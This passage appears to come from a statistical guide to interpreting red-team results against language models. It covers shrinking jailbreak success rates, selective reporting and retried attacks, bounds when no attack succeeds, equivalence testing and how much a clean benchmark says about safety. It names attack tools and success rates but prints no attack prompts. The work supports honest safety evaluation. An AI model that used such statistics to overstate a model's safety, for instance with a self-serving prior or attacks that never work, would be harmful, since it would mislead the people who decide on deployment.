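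The symmetry ends when only results that clear a threshold are selected. As the threshold gets stricter, the raw estimate's bias grows, while the shrunk estimate's bias falls toward zero. The shrunk estimate is slightly biased at mild thresholds because the sign of the true effect is uncertain. An estimate near zero may come from a positive or a negative effect, so the average magnitude of the effect is larger than the magnitude of its average. Far from zero, the sign is no longer in doubt. Success rates are never negative, so the table shows no leftover bias.

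People often describe shrinkage as accepting some bias to reduce variance, which is true for a single attack. An attack whose true rate is 20% scores 4 out of 20 on average, so its shrunk estimate would average 15% over many repeated studies. A's shrunk estimate was exactly 20% because luck raised its test score and the prior lowered the estimate by about the same amount. Van Zwet and Cator think the usual description undersells shrinkage, since anyone who looks only at the interesting results has to shrink to reduce bias.

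The guarantee applies to the attacks that the prior describes as a group. It requires that the prior fits and that the selection depended only on scores the team included in the model.

### Tests on red-team data

Researchers have begun to use these models on attack data, though mostly to pool requests.

In the largest test, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the independence formula. Their beta distribution describes how success varies across 159 requests within one attack on one model. They tested twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each request, they made 10,000 attempts to measure the actual success rates, then used only 100 of them to make the predictions.

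Their preferred version anchors the prediction to the measured rate at the smaller number of attempts:

rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^a

Only *a* comes from the fitted beta distribution. A small *a* means that many requests are close to unbreakable, so extra attempts raise the success rate only a little. For the ADV-LLM attack on GPT-4.1-mini, scored by one of the judges, the fitted *a* was 0.16. With that value, a success rate of 64% within 100 attempts would grow to only 75% within 1,000.

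The method still predicts well with less data. With ten attempts per request, it predicted one attack's rate at fifty attempts to within 0.25 points, while the observed-rate formula was off by 22.7 points. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9. With the total held to about 800 attempts, 80 requests with ten attempts each gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for 159 requests with five attempts each and 3.5 for 40 requests with twenty each.

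The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to an excess of requests that nearly always or nearly never succeed, which a mixture could handle. Prediction errors stayed small even in those cases, but they were more often underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is.

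*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* pools requests by grouping prompts with similar wording. It gives every prompt in a group the same success rate and then averages over the groups, treating the number of groups as unknown. On four attack sets from Garak, run against two small open models with 25 samples per prompt, this cut the error in predicting held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignore the grouping. It also changed some of the estimated success rates. For one attack set, the plain average was 31%, while the grouped estimate was 25% or 26%, depending on how the software measured similarity, and 20% when people grouped the prompts. A large family of near-identical prompts had raised the plain average.

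Each group in that model starts from a uniform prior, so data from one group don't affect the estimates for the others. The gain comes from no longer counting the same prompt many times.

In a third example, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses a Bayesian mixed-effects model to compare human-rated attack success across models, languages and input types. The statistical model gives each prompt and rater a separate adjustment and shrinks those adjustments toward zero, so one harsh rater or easy prompt has less influence on the comparison. The paper counts any output rated above the lowest of five harm levels as a success, a generous definition that pooling does not change.

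The team wants to shrink A's success rate toward the rates of other attacks, which none of these three papers does. The arithmetic is the same, but a beta distribution that fits 159 requests well might fit twelve attacks badly, particularly if one of them is like B.

### Tests on ordinary benchmarks

The closest test of that use comes from ordinary question-answering. Besides pooling questions, Tironi and colleagues pooled prompt templates, treating each template's score as a draw from a shared distribution. A prompt template applied to many questions has the same structure as an attack applied to many requests. On three benchmarks, their mixture model estimated the spread of scores across templates with 46% less error on average than another method that used the same observations. With 300 observed answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the mixture's error was 3.7 points and the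 other method's was 8.5. A third method, which also used information about the templates' wording, did better than the mixture on one benchmark and, when more answers were observed, on another.

Their main experiment covered 104 pairings of a model with a mathematics or graduate-level science benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task. They used five trials per task to estimate how models would do over sixty trials, and averaged the errors for two measures: the chance of succeeding on every trial, and the chance of at least one success averaged over all horizons up to sixty trials.

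| Benchmark group | Tasks per fit | Error using each task's observed rate | Error using the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (competition mathematics) | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Math (competition mathematics) | 30–53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The group with the most tasks gained the most, and every fit in that group used one beta distribution, so the extra components didn't cause the gain. On thirty tasks, the 95% intervals contained the reference value for all twenty models tested, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. When the number of trials already reached the target horizon, direct counting beat the mixture in all six comparisons. Pooling therefore helps a red team when it has to extrapolate, but direct counting is better when it has enough attempts.

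Tironi and colleagues list a limitation that matters for A. Their model does not account for all the units facing the same questions. If the twelve attacks share twenty requests and three of those requests are easy, all twelve scores rise together. The beta-binomial fit would treat this shared boost as a property of attacks in general.

Generalised linear mixed models deal with this by giving each request its own difficulty. They model the log-odds of success as a sum of contributions from the attack and the request. Keller and colleagues tested such models on 22 leading language models and three ordinary benchmarks. When the statistical assumptions held, the estimates of accuracy on new questions were close to plain averages and the intervals were narrower. NIST, which published the work, states that the extra precision comes from extra assumptions.

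The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation among repeated answers to the same question. Language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but the sources of variation differed. On questions about small tables, a language model tended to give the same result each time it saw a question, and the questions differed a good deal in difficulty. On questions about logical validity, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and repeated answers to the same question were less consistent. This difference matters to a red team because testing more requests helps in the first case, while making more attempts at each request helps in the second.

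Luettgau and colleagues use the same family of models with Bayesian priors. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with 47% accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with 84%. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. Both numbers are valid, but the first depends on how many questions each domain happens to have. In another example, AI agents attempted 165 tasks ten times each, and most tasks were either always solved or never solved. A beta-binomial model explained those results better than an ordinary binomial one, for much the same reason that the independence formula overestimates success on repeated attacks.

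The framework is meant for samples of fewer than 20 per evaluation. Its coding and reasoning examples had thousands of questions, so they don't test how it performs on samples that small. The agent example had ten repeats per task but 11,650 observations in total. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, all the data came from public benchmarks, and the paper mentions red-teaming only as a possible extension. A follow-up using the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates.

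The best evidence on how far a prior generalizes is discouraging. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, built a beta prior from 17.7 million public evaluation results and used it to predict how an AI system would do on a benchmark new to it. They fixed the prior's weight at two requests and updated the prior on up to 31 observed outcomes. They scored predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

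Across 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the method scored 0.2003 (lower is better), averaged over the different numbers of observed outcomes. Replacing the estimated prior mean with 50% gave a slightly better score of 0.1996. Giving the public data more weight worsened the score to 0.209 at a weight of eight and 0.229 at a weight of 32. In some of the benchmarks a positive outcome means a successful attack, but the paper reports no separate result for those.

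The best weight in that experiment was 2, close to the 2.4 from the running example when the fit included B. In both cases the units were too different from one another to reveal much about a new one. A weight of 20 is much easier to justify for the team's other attacks on the same model, scored by the same people on the same kind of request, than for a large archive of unrelated evaluations.

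## When shrinkage gives a wrong rate

Shrinkage brought Attack A's rate down from 30% to its true 20% because the Beta(2, 18) prior described the team's attacks well. A different prior could have left it at 30%, and the same prior cuts Attack B's rate from 90% to 50%. The output doesn't show whether the prior fits, since the formula returns an estimate and an interval for any prior.

### Flat priors

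A team with no opinion about an attack might choose a uniform prior, but that prior does not protect against the winner's curse. It raises A's estimate to 32%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%. If true rates follow Beta(2, 18), only 80% of the attacks that score 6 have a true rate inside that interval, and nearly all the rest fall below it.

Yekutieli found a larger failure in a simulation of 100,000 noisily measured effects, most of them close to zero. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with the false discovery rate set at 20%, selected 932 as findings. Intervals based on a flat prior contained the true value for 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the findings (610 of 932). Intervals based on the prior that generated the effects contained the true value for 95.3% of the findings (888 of 932).

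Wider intervals can also fix coverage without a prior. In the same simulation, extending each finding's interval from 1.96 to 3.5 standard errors on either side cut the misses to 4.6%. But those intervals are still centred on the inflated estimates, so readers can't tell from them what the true value probably is.

Under selective reporting, a flat prior makes the strong assumption that results need almost no correction. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain this with a measurement that researchers report only if it is positive. If the true value is large, nearly every measurement is reported and there is little bias to correct. If it is small, the reported measurements are mostly high by chance. A flat prior puts most of its probability on large values, where little correction is needed. For success rates, a uniform prior gives a 69% probability to rates above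 31%. At those rates, an attack tested on twenty requests has at least an 80% chance of passing the 0.05 threshold.

Flat priors also produce overconfident conclusions. The blog post *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) describes the apparent paradox that adding prior information tends to give weaker, more plausible conclusions. A's result shows the same pattern, with a 99.7% chance of beating the 10% baseline under the uniform prior and a 96% chance under Beta(2, 18).

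### Priors fitted to published successes

A prior can also be informative and wrong. Suppose another group tested many attacks whose true rates followed Beta(2, 18), and published only those with at least 5 successes out of 20. The published rates average 30%, but the true rates average 20% for those attacks and 10% for all the attacks. A team that centred its prior on the published rates, with a weight of 20 requests, would use Beta(6, 14). A's estimate would be (6 + 6)/(20 + 20), or 30%, the same as before shrinkage. The estimate for an attack that succeeded 2 times out of 20 would rise from 10% to 20%.

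Fitting the prior properly to these published scores makes the estimates worse. If twenty-request scores all came from attacks with a true rate of 30%, their variance would be about 4.2. The published scores have a variance of only 1.6, because the threshold removed all the low ones. This is less variance than chance alone would produce, so the maximum-likelihood fit gives the prior unlimited weight. Every new attack then gets an estimate of 30%, including one that failed on all twenty requests.

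Before using a prior from the literature, the team can check for selective reporting. If the published scores vary less than expected from binomial sampling, or if almost none are near the baseline, somebody has probably left results out.

### Attacks that are really exceptional

Under the Beta(2, 18) prior, B's 95% interval runs from 35% to 65%, which doesn't overlap the exact interval from the data alone (68% to 99%). A team that reported the shrunk estimate of 50% would hide its most important finding.

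The previous section avoided this by adding a uniform component to the prior. A team that has some idea of what a breakthrough looks like can be more specific, for example by giving a weight of 95% to Beta(2, 18) and 5% to Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 90%. The calculation for B goes as follows:

1. Find the chance of 18 successes out of 20 under each component. It is about one in 21 million under Beta(2, 18) and 15.6% under Beta(9, 1).
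2. Multiply each chance by its component's weight, 0.95 or 0.05. Dividing each product by their total gives the updated weights, and the breakthrough component now has more than 99.99%.
3. Average the two components' estimates using the updated weights. These are 50% under Beta(2, 18) and (9 + 18)/(10 + 20), or 90%, under Beta(9, 1), so the result is 90%.

A's observed score has a probability of 2.7% under Beta(2, 18) and 0.03% under Beta(9, 1), so the breakthrough component gets a weight of 0.06% and A's estimate stays at 20%.

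Scores between A's and B's are harder to estimate.

| Successes out of 20 | Estimate with Beta(2, 18) only | Estimate with the mixture | Updated weight of the breakthrough component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| 11 | 33% | 47% | 42% |
| 12 | 35% | 62% | 76% |
| 18 | 50% | 90% | over 99.99% |

Increasing the successes from 10 to 12 raises the estimate by 27 points. At 11 successes, the posterior has one peak near 32% and another near 67%. Its average, 47%, falls between them, where the true rate is unlikely to be. If the team had given breakthroughs a weight of 1% instead of 5%, the estimate for 11 successes would be 37%, while B's would still be 90%. An attack with a middling score needs more requests, and the team should report both peaks until it has run them.

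When software chooses the number of components in a mixture, the results can look more certain than they are. Tironi and colleagues treat the chosen number as fixed when they calculate their intervals, so the intervals do not reflect uncertainty about whether the extra component belongs in the prior.

A heavy-tailed prior, which makes extreme values more plausible than a bell curve does, gives a smoother result. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version for Meta's A/B tests, in which the company randomly shows users different versions of a product. Ordinary shrinkage multiplies every effect by the same factor, so the largest effects lose the most. Their method gives each effect *b* its own prior variance:

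v = (b² + τ²)/4

estimate = b × v/(v + se²)

As *b* grows, *v* grows much faster, and the amount of shrinkage falls toward zero. With the figures from the last section (a standard error of 6.7 points and a spread, τ, of 6.5 points), A's gain of 20 points over the baseline becomes 14, for a rate of 24%. B's gain of 80 points becomes 78, for a rate of 88%. Uniform shrinkage with the same figures would give about 20% and 49%. The method therefore shrinks B's rate much less than uniform shrinkage does, but it also corrects A's rate less. It assumes bell-curve errors, which are only a rough approximation with twenty requests.

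### Too few attacks, or attacks too different

A team can estimate a prior from its own attacks only if it has enough of them. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that a bell-curve prior contains so much information about its own shape that learning it from experience would take dozens of true effects, and perhaps thousands. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, drew samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 values from a known bell curve. The samples of 10 and 100 reproduced the curve poorly, and 1,000 gave only a fair fit. A red team's task is harder because it has only noisy scores instead of true values.

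Suppose the team had tried four attacks, which succeeded on 6, 3, 3 and 2 of 20 requests. Four equally good attacks would vary about this much by chance, so the maximum-likelihood fit gives the prior unlimited weight and estimates a 17.5% success rate for all four. But eighty requests are far too few to show that the attacks are equally good. With so few attacks, the team should either use a prior with a stated weight or average over many plausible weights, and should expect a wide interval either way.

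Pooling also assumes that the team had no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect one attack to do better than another. This assumption fails if the twelve attacks include two very different techniques. Suppose A and the attacks that scored 4, 3 and 3 are versions of one technique, and the seven weakest attacks are versions of another. The first group averages 20% and the second about 4%. Shrinking A toward its own group's average, with a weight of 20 requests, gives an estimate of 25%, compared with 20% when all twelve attacks are pooled.

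The team must define the groups by technique before it sees any scores. If it groups the four highest-scoring attacks after seeing the results, their average is inflated for the same reason A's rate is, and shrinking toward that average corrects too little. With only four attacks in the group, the fitted weight would also be unreliable.

### Priors chosen by an interested party

People who choose priors may have a stake in the result. An attack's author benefits from a high success rate and the model's developer from a low one, and each can find a reasonable-sounding prior that favors the result they want.

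| Prior | Who might choose it | A's estimate | A's 95% interval | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Someone who wants to seem neutral | 32% | 15% to 52% | 86% |
| Beta(6, 14) | An attack's author, citing published rates | 30% | 17% to 45% | 60% |
| Beta(2, 18) | The team, from its other attacks | 20% | 9% to 34% | 50% |
| 95% Beta(2, 18), 5% Beta(9, 1) | The team, allowing for breakthroughs | 20% | 9% to 34% | 90% |
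| Beta(10, 90) | A developer who thinks attacks barely work | 13% | 8% to 20% | 23% |

People who evaluate a method under their own prior tend to approve of it. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, describes an investigator who checks the data repeatedly without adjusting the decision threshold. Under the prior used for the analysis, the investigator would put the risk of wrongly declaring a treatment effective well below 5%. The paper contrasts this investigator with a more sceptical reviewer, whose prior allows only smaller effects.

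A table like the one above is a good way to report sensitivity to the prior, as long as the team chooses the priors before the results come in and includes one that an opponent would accept. The raw counts, here 6 and 20, should appear next to the table so that readers can apply a different prior.

The team can also report how strong a prior would have to be to change the conclusion. With a prior centred on the 10% baseline, A's estimate stays above 15% until the prior's weight reaches 60 requests, three times as many as the team ran. Critics who think a prior that strong is reasonable can then explain why.

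B's estimate ranges from 23% to 90% in the table, but most of that range comes from priors that B's score rules out. Beta(10, 90) makes 18 successes out of 20 so improbable that anyone who held that prior should abandon it after seeing B's score. A's score is compatible with all five priors, so its range of 13% to 32% reflects real uncertainty.

### Whether selection changes a posterior

According to the last section, choosing attacks by their scores doesn't bias their shrunk estimates. Statisticians have argued about this since at least 1994, when Philip Dawid published *Selection paradoxes of Bayesian inference*. Dawid argued that knowing how someone chose what to look at doesn't change the posterior, because the choice depends only on the data, and the posterior already takes all the data into account.

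Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (2008) illustrates this with ten simulated drugs. Their true effects come from a known bell curve, and the measurement error has four times the variance of that curve, so the formula puts the expected true effect at one fifth of the measured one. When Senn picked a drug at random in each of 500 runs, the true effect rose by an average of 0.19 for each unit of measured effect. The increase was 0.20 in another 500 runs where Senn picked the drug with the highest measurement. The formula therefore shrank the highest measurements by the right amount, with no further correction for selection.

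The other nine results make no difference, which many people find odd. In the 2013 post, Senn explains that claiming to know the prior exactly amounts to claiming the information from thousands of earlier treatments, each measured with enormous samples. Nine more noisy results add practically nothing to that.

The other results do matter if the prior is uncertain. Senn also considers drugs from a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. In this example, the best drug measures 3 and the others average 1, in units of the prior's standard deviation, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. If the prior is fully known, the best drug's estimate is 2, however many drugs the researchers tested. If the class average is unknown and all the drugs in the class have the same true effect, the estimate falls from 1.6 with two drugs to about 1.3 with five and about 1.0 with a hundred.

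The estimate for the best drug depends on the other drugs' measurements, but once those are in the model, it makes no difference that the drug was the best. A red team that fits its prior to all twelve scores therefore needs no further correction for selection. Selection does matter for a reader who sees only A's score. When Senn repeated the simulation with uncertain class averages, the relation between measured and true effects differed between the best of ten drugs and a drug picked at random. If a measurement is the highest of ten, the other nine were lower, which suggests that the class is weaker than the winner makes it look.

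Dawid didn't think the argument justified ignoring selection. According to Senn, Dawid thought convenient standard priors often build in unreasonable certainty. In a comment on the 2013 post, Dawid warned that when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, "the sensitivity of Bayesian inference to the choice of prior can be enormously inflated".

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the attacks the prior describes. Every useless attack that reaches 5 successes gets an estimate of at least 17.5% under Beta(2, 18), although its true rate is 10%. Estimates for stronger attacks are too low, which balances this error in the average. Rasines and Young simulated the problem with a correct prior, keeping only positive measurements. When the true value was low, the 90% intervals contained it less than 90% of the time, even for a value that still had a 13% chance of producing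 a positive measurement. They doubt that most Bayesians would accept this behaviour just because it averages out.

### Retrying one attack until it works

Dawid's argument also depends on what the selection acts on. Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, imagine a scientist who runs experiments of twenty trials each and consults a statistician only after seeing 0 or 1 successes. They compare a case where each experiment has its own success rate, drawn from the prior, with one where all the experiments share a single unknown rate and the scientist repeats the experiment until a low count turns up.

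With a uniform prior, the statistician's 95% intervals are as follows.

| Successes out of 20 | Each experiment has its own rate | One rate, retried until 0 or 1 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0.3% to 69.8% |
| 1 | 1.2% to 23.8% | 6.2% to 97.8% |

With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for the rate is 2.5% to 97.5% before any data. If the scientist was always going to report a count of 0 or 1, a count of 1 is weak evidence about the rate. It slightly favors higher values, because a very low rate would usually have given 0. But when each experiment has its own rate, low counts come mostly from experiments with low rates, so the ordinary posterior is right.

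Yekutieli has a similar example about students. Their true ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their measured ability adds noise of the same size. Colleges admit the students who measure above 0. A professor whose student measured 1 should estimate a true ability of 0.5, with no further correction, because admission selects each student's ability and measurement together. Yekutieli then supposes that a high-school teacher makes a prediction for every student, but always from a measurement above 0. Weak students then get predictions too, based on unusually lucky measurements, so the right estimate for a measurement of 1 is only 0.10.

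Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction in product testing. A company needs no extra correction when it tests many different changes and launches the best, if its prior is right, but it does need one when it tests a single change repeatedly and estimates the effect only from the tests that passed.

For a red team, trying twelve different attacks is like testing many different changes. Each attack has its own true rate, so A's estimate stays at 20% even though the team picked A for its score. Retrying one attack on the same model, with a fresh batch of twenty requests each time, is like testing one change repeatedly. The true rate doesn't change between batches, and if the team reports only the first batch with 5 or more successes, the ordinary posterior is too high.

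The correction divides the chance of the observed score at each true rate *p* by the chance of reaching at least 5 successes at that rate. The posterior is then proportional to

p^7 × (1 − p)^31 / P(5 or more successes out of 20 at rate p)

The numerator is the ordinary Beta(8, 32) posterior, which has a mean of 20%. Dividing by the chance of passing lowers the mean to about 12.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 27%. The chance that A beats the baseline falls from 96% to 60%.

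The division has such a large effect because even a useless attack eventually passes if the team keeps trying. Six successes out of 20 are 12.3 times as likely at a true rate of 20% as at 10%. Among batches that pass, a score of exactly 6 is only 1.4 times as likely, because 29% of passing batches have that score at the higher rate and 21% at the lower one. With the first section's prior, in which one attack in ten is real, the division lowers the chance that A is real from 58% to 14%.

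Keeping the failed batches makes the correction unnecessary. Mandel and Rinott say that when the underlying rate is the same on every retry, the best honest option is to combine all the data. If A had scored 2, then 3, then 6, the team would have 11 successes out of 60, and a Beta(2, 18) prior would give an estimate of 13/80, or 16%. This estimate is also more precise than the corrected one, which has to allow for any number of missing batches.

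Stopping early is less harmful than discarding batches, as long as the team counts every attempt. A tester who stops after 2 successes in 3 requests has an observed rate of 67%, which a Beta(2, 18) prior shrinks to 4/23, or 17%. By Dawid's reasoning, the stopping rule doesn't change that figure. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, argue that this relies on the prior treating the stopping threshold as unrelated to the true effect. If the two are connected, for instance because a tester who expects a strong attack sets a higher bar, the posterior mean includes a correction much like the frequentist one. They also describe a design in which researchers run the whole study and then delete everything after the point where the running average peaked, which is a different problem from stopping at that point because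 results have been deleted.

Some red-team work falls between the two cases. For example, five wordings of one attack probably have different but similar true rates. If the team kept all five scores, it can use a hierarchical model that treats the wordings as a group. If it kept only the best score, Rasines and Young would use the corrected posterior by default, because it is often unclear which case applies. If the twelve attacks really were separate, that default would underestimate A's rate, putting it at 12.5% instead of 20%.

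The corrected posterior isn't always well calibrated either. García Rasines and Young (2026) prove in *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* that with large samples it behaves as if the prior were flat. They show that its intervals then often contain a fixed true value less frequently than they should, particularly when selection is one-sided, as it is when only high scores are published.

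The calculation also needs the exact selection rule. If the team had been waiting for 6 successes instead of 5, A's score of 6 would only just have passed, and the corrected mean would be about 9%, below the prior mean of 10%. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, call the problem ill-posed when the rule is completely unknown, because many combinations of a true rate and a selection rule would explain the same published score.

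## Reading a test in which no attack succeeds

Small samples can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Three of the team's twelve attacks succeeded on none of their twenty requests. That doesn't show that the model resists them, though a write-up could easily say so. An attack that works 10% of the time, the same rate as plain asking, scores 0 out of 20 in about one study in eight. This mistake matters more when every attack fails and a developer, who has reasons to prefer a low success rate, presents the result as proof of safety.

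### What 0 out of 20 rules out

An attack with a true rate of *p* fails on all *n* independent requests with probability (1 − p)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives the formula:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twenty requests the bound is 14%. An attack with a higher true rate would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of studies. The 10% baseline is below the bound, so the team can't even rule out that the attack works better than plain asking. (The two-sided intervals in earlier sections leave 2.5% at each end, which would raise the upper limit to 17%.)

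The rule of three approximates the same bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or 15% for twenty requests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples above 30, so a team with twenty requests should use the exact formula. The rule is more useful for planning, because it makes it easy to see that a 1% bound takes about 300 requests.

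The shrunk estimate is much lower. With the Beta(2, 18) prior from the team's other attacks, 0 successes in 20 attempts gives 2/40, or 5%. That is the best single guess at the true rate if this attack resembles the others, and the team should use it to rank attacks or predict next month's results. It isn't an upper limit, because the same posterior leaves a 9% chance that the true rate is above 10%. The 14% bound needs no assumption about other attacks, but it is a poor estimate of the rate. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can assign such a side effect a higher frequency than its true one.

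Suppose a new model withstands all twelve attacks, for 0 successes in 240 requests. If the attacks share one true success rate, the upper bound on that rate is 1.2%. But if eleven never work and one sometimes does, only the twenty requests for that one attack could have succeeded, and the upper bound on its rate is still 14%. A defender who worries about the strongest attack can use the other 220 requests to lower that bound only by assuming that the attacks are similar.

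### From 6 successes to 2

Suppose the team runs Attack A on a newer model and gets 2 successes out of 20, down from 6 on the old one. The success rate has fallen by two thirds, but Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.24. A fall to 1 success would have given 0.09, and only a fall to 0 would have been significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.02.

Readers learn little if a developer reports only that attack success dropped from 30% to 10%, or if a critic replies only that the difference was not significant. A 95% interval for the improvement, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −5 to 43 percentage points, so the new model could be far more robust than the old one or slightly less robust. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 20% to 10%, the team would have needed about 200 requests per model.

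To show that two rates are close, a team uses equivalence testing. It chooses a margin *m*, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least *m* in either direction. The team then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the new rate is higher by *m* or more and one of the hypothesis that it is lower by *m* or more. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the team can declare the rates equivalent within the margin. In practice, the team checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and *m*.

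*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the method to smaller versions of language models that their makers describe as nearly as good as the originals. The researchers committed in advance not to conclude that two models were equivalent just because they found no difference, since a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

For Attack A, the 90% interval for the improvement runs from −1 to 40 points, so the team can show neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent within any margin below about 40 points. Even if both models had scored 2 out of 20, the interval would extend about 17 points on each side of zero. If both true rates were 10%, showing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power would take about 620 requests per model. A developer who claims only that an update did not make a model less safe needs just one of the two one-sided tests used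 to show equivalence, which takes somewhat fewer requests.

The margin must be based on the consequences of a difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how the software wrapped around a model affects its safety scores, uses 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. By that standard, 4 of its 12 comparisons were equivalent. One kind of wrapper produced an overall difference that was both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within the margin, which can happen when a sample is large enough to detect an effect too small to matter. The paper also warns that 2 points mean something different at a baseline of 98% than at 70%.

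Researchers who calculate the margin from the data afterwards can say only which differences the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes this distinction for its own results. One 33-item replication had an estimated effect close to zero but excluded only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper calls it inconclusive.

### How far a clean result should move an opinion

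An upper bound says which rates are implausible, but a regulator may want to know how much a test with no successes should change the odds that a model is dangerous. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses: a riskier model with a true rate of *p*, and a safer one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If the two models' attack success rates are 20% and 10%, the team's twenty requests are 10.5 times as likely to produce no successes with the safer model (a likelihood ratio of 0.095), which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result is only 1.1 times as likely with the safer model, because even the riskier one would produce no successes in 82% of such studies.

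Kaur calculates how many independent requests it would take, without a single success, to support stronger conclusions.

| What the clean result should achieve | Riskier rate 1% | Riskier rate 0.1% | Riskier rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds toward safety twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the riskier model's chance of a clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
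| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The appropriate row depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds before the test are even, the developer needs evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold toward safety to justify release.

Some public test sets are large enough to meet the numbers in the first column. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a run in which no attack succeeds supports a tenfold shift at a 1% rate. Comparing two models takes more requests. Kaur estimates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires 3,679 per model, even with a one-sided test.

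The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so any limit on requests implies a rate below which a clean result provides almost no evidence. Kaur assumes that 100,000 requests is the most anyone could feasibly run. Even if all of them came back clean, the odds would change by less than a factor of two for rates below about 1 in 72,000, and by less than a factor of ten for rates below about 1 in 22,000. Ten times as many requests would lower both thresholds tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has a rate that low, because the underlying rates are largely unmeasured. For dangers that do, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

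Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure of the model's safeguards, and puts the ratio at 1.4 for 520 requests and a 1% rate. At those numbers both results favour the safer model, the clean result by a factor of 13.7 and the single failure by a factor of 6.8. The single failure favours it because the riskier model would be expected to fail about five times. Below a rate of about 0.27%, one failure in 520 requests favours the riskier model.

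### Attacks that can't tell models apart

Because a success rate depends on the attack as well as the model, Kaur replaces the two rates with the chances that a given procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. Suppose an expert's campaign of repeated probing breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, because such campaigns fail against 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If each request in a fixed benchmark had a 0.1% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance against a safe one, about 4,400 requests would have to fail to provide the same evidence.

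If the campaign breaks 90% of both well-defended and poorly defended models, its failure is equally likely for either kind and leaves the odds unchanged. If it breaks 90% of poorly defended models and 85% of well-defended ones, five failures in a row shift the odds 7.6-fold, less than one failure of the campaign that discriminates well. Attack B's 90% success rate makes it a serious attack, but the rate alone doesn't show whether B distinguishes a well-defended model from a poorly defended one.

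The opposite case is probably more common in small studies. If an attack hardly ever works on any model, its failure on one of them is no evidence that the model is safe. The team's three attacks that never succeeded may be of this kind, and if so, running them on a new model would almost guarantee a reassuring result. The team can check for this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the attacks fail there too, the test is weak. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

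### When the requests are not independent

Kaur's sample sizes assume that each request is an independent trial. Kaur gives the usual correction for clustered requests but does not apply it in the table of sample sizes.

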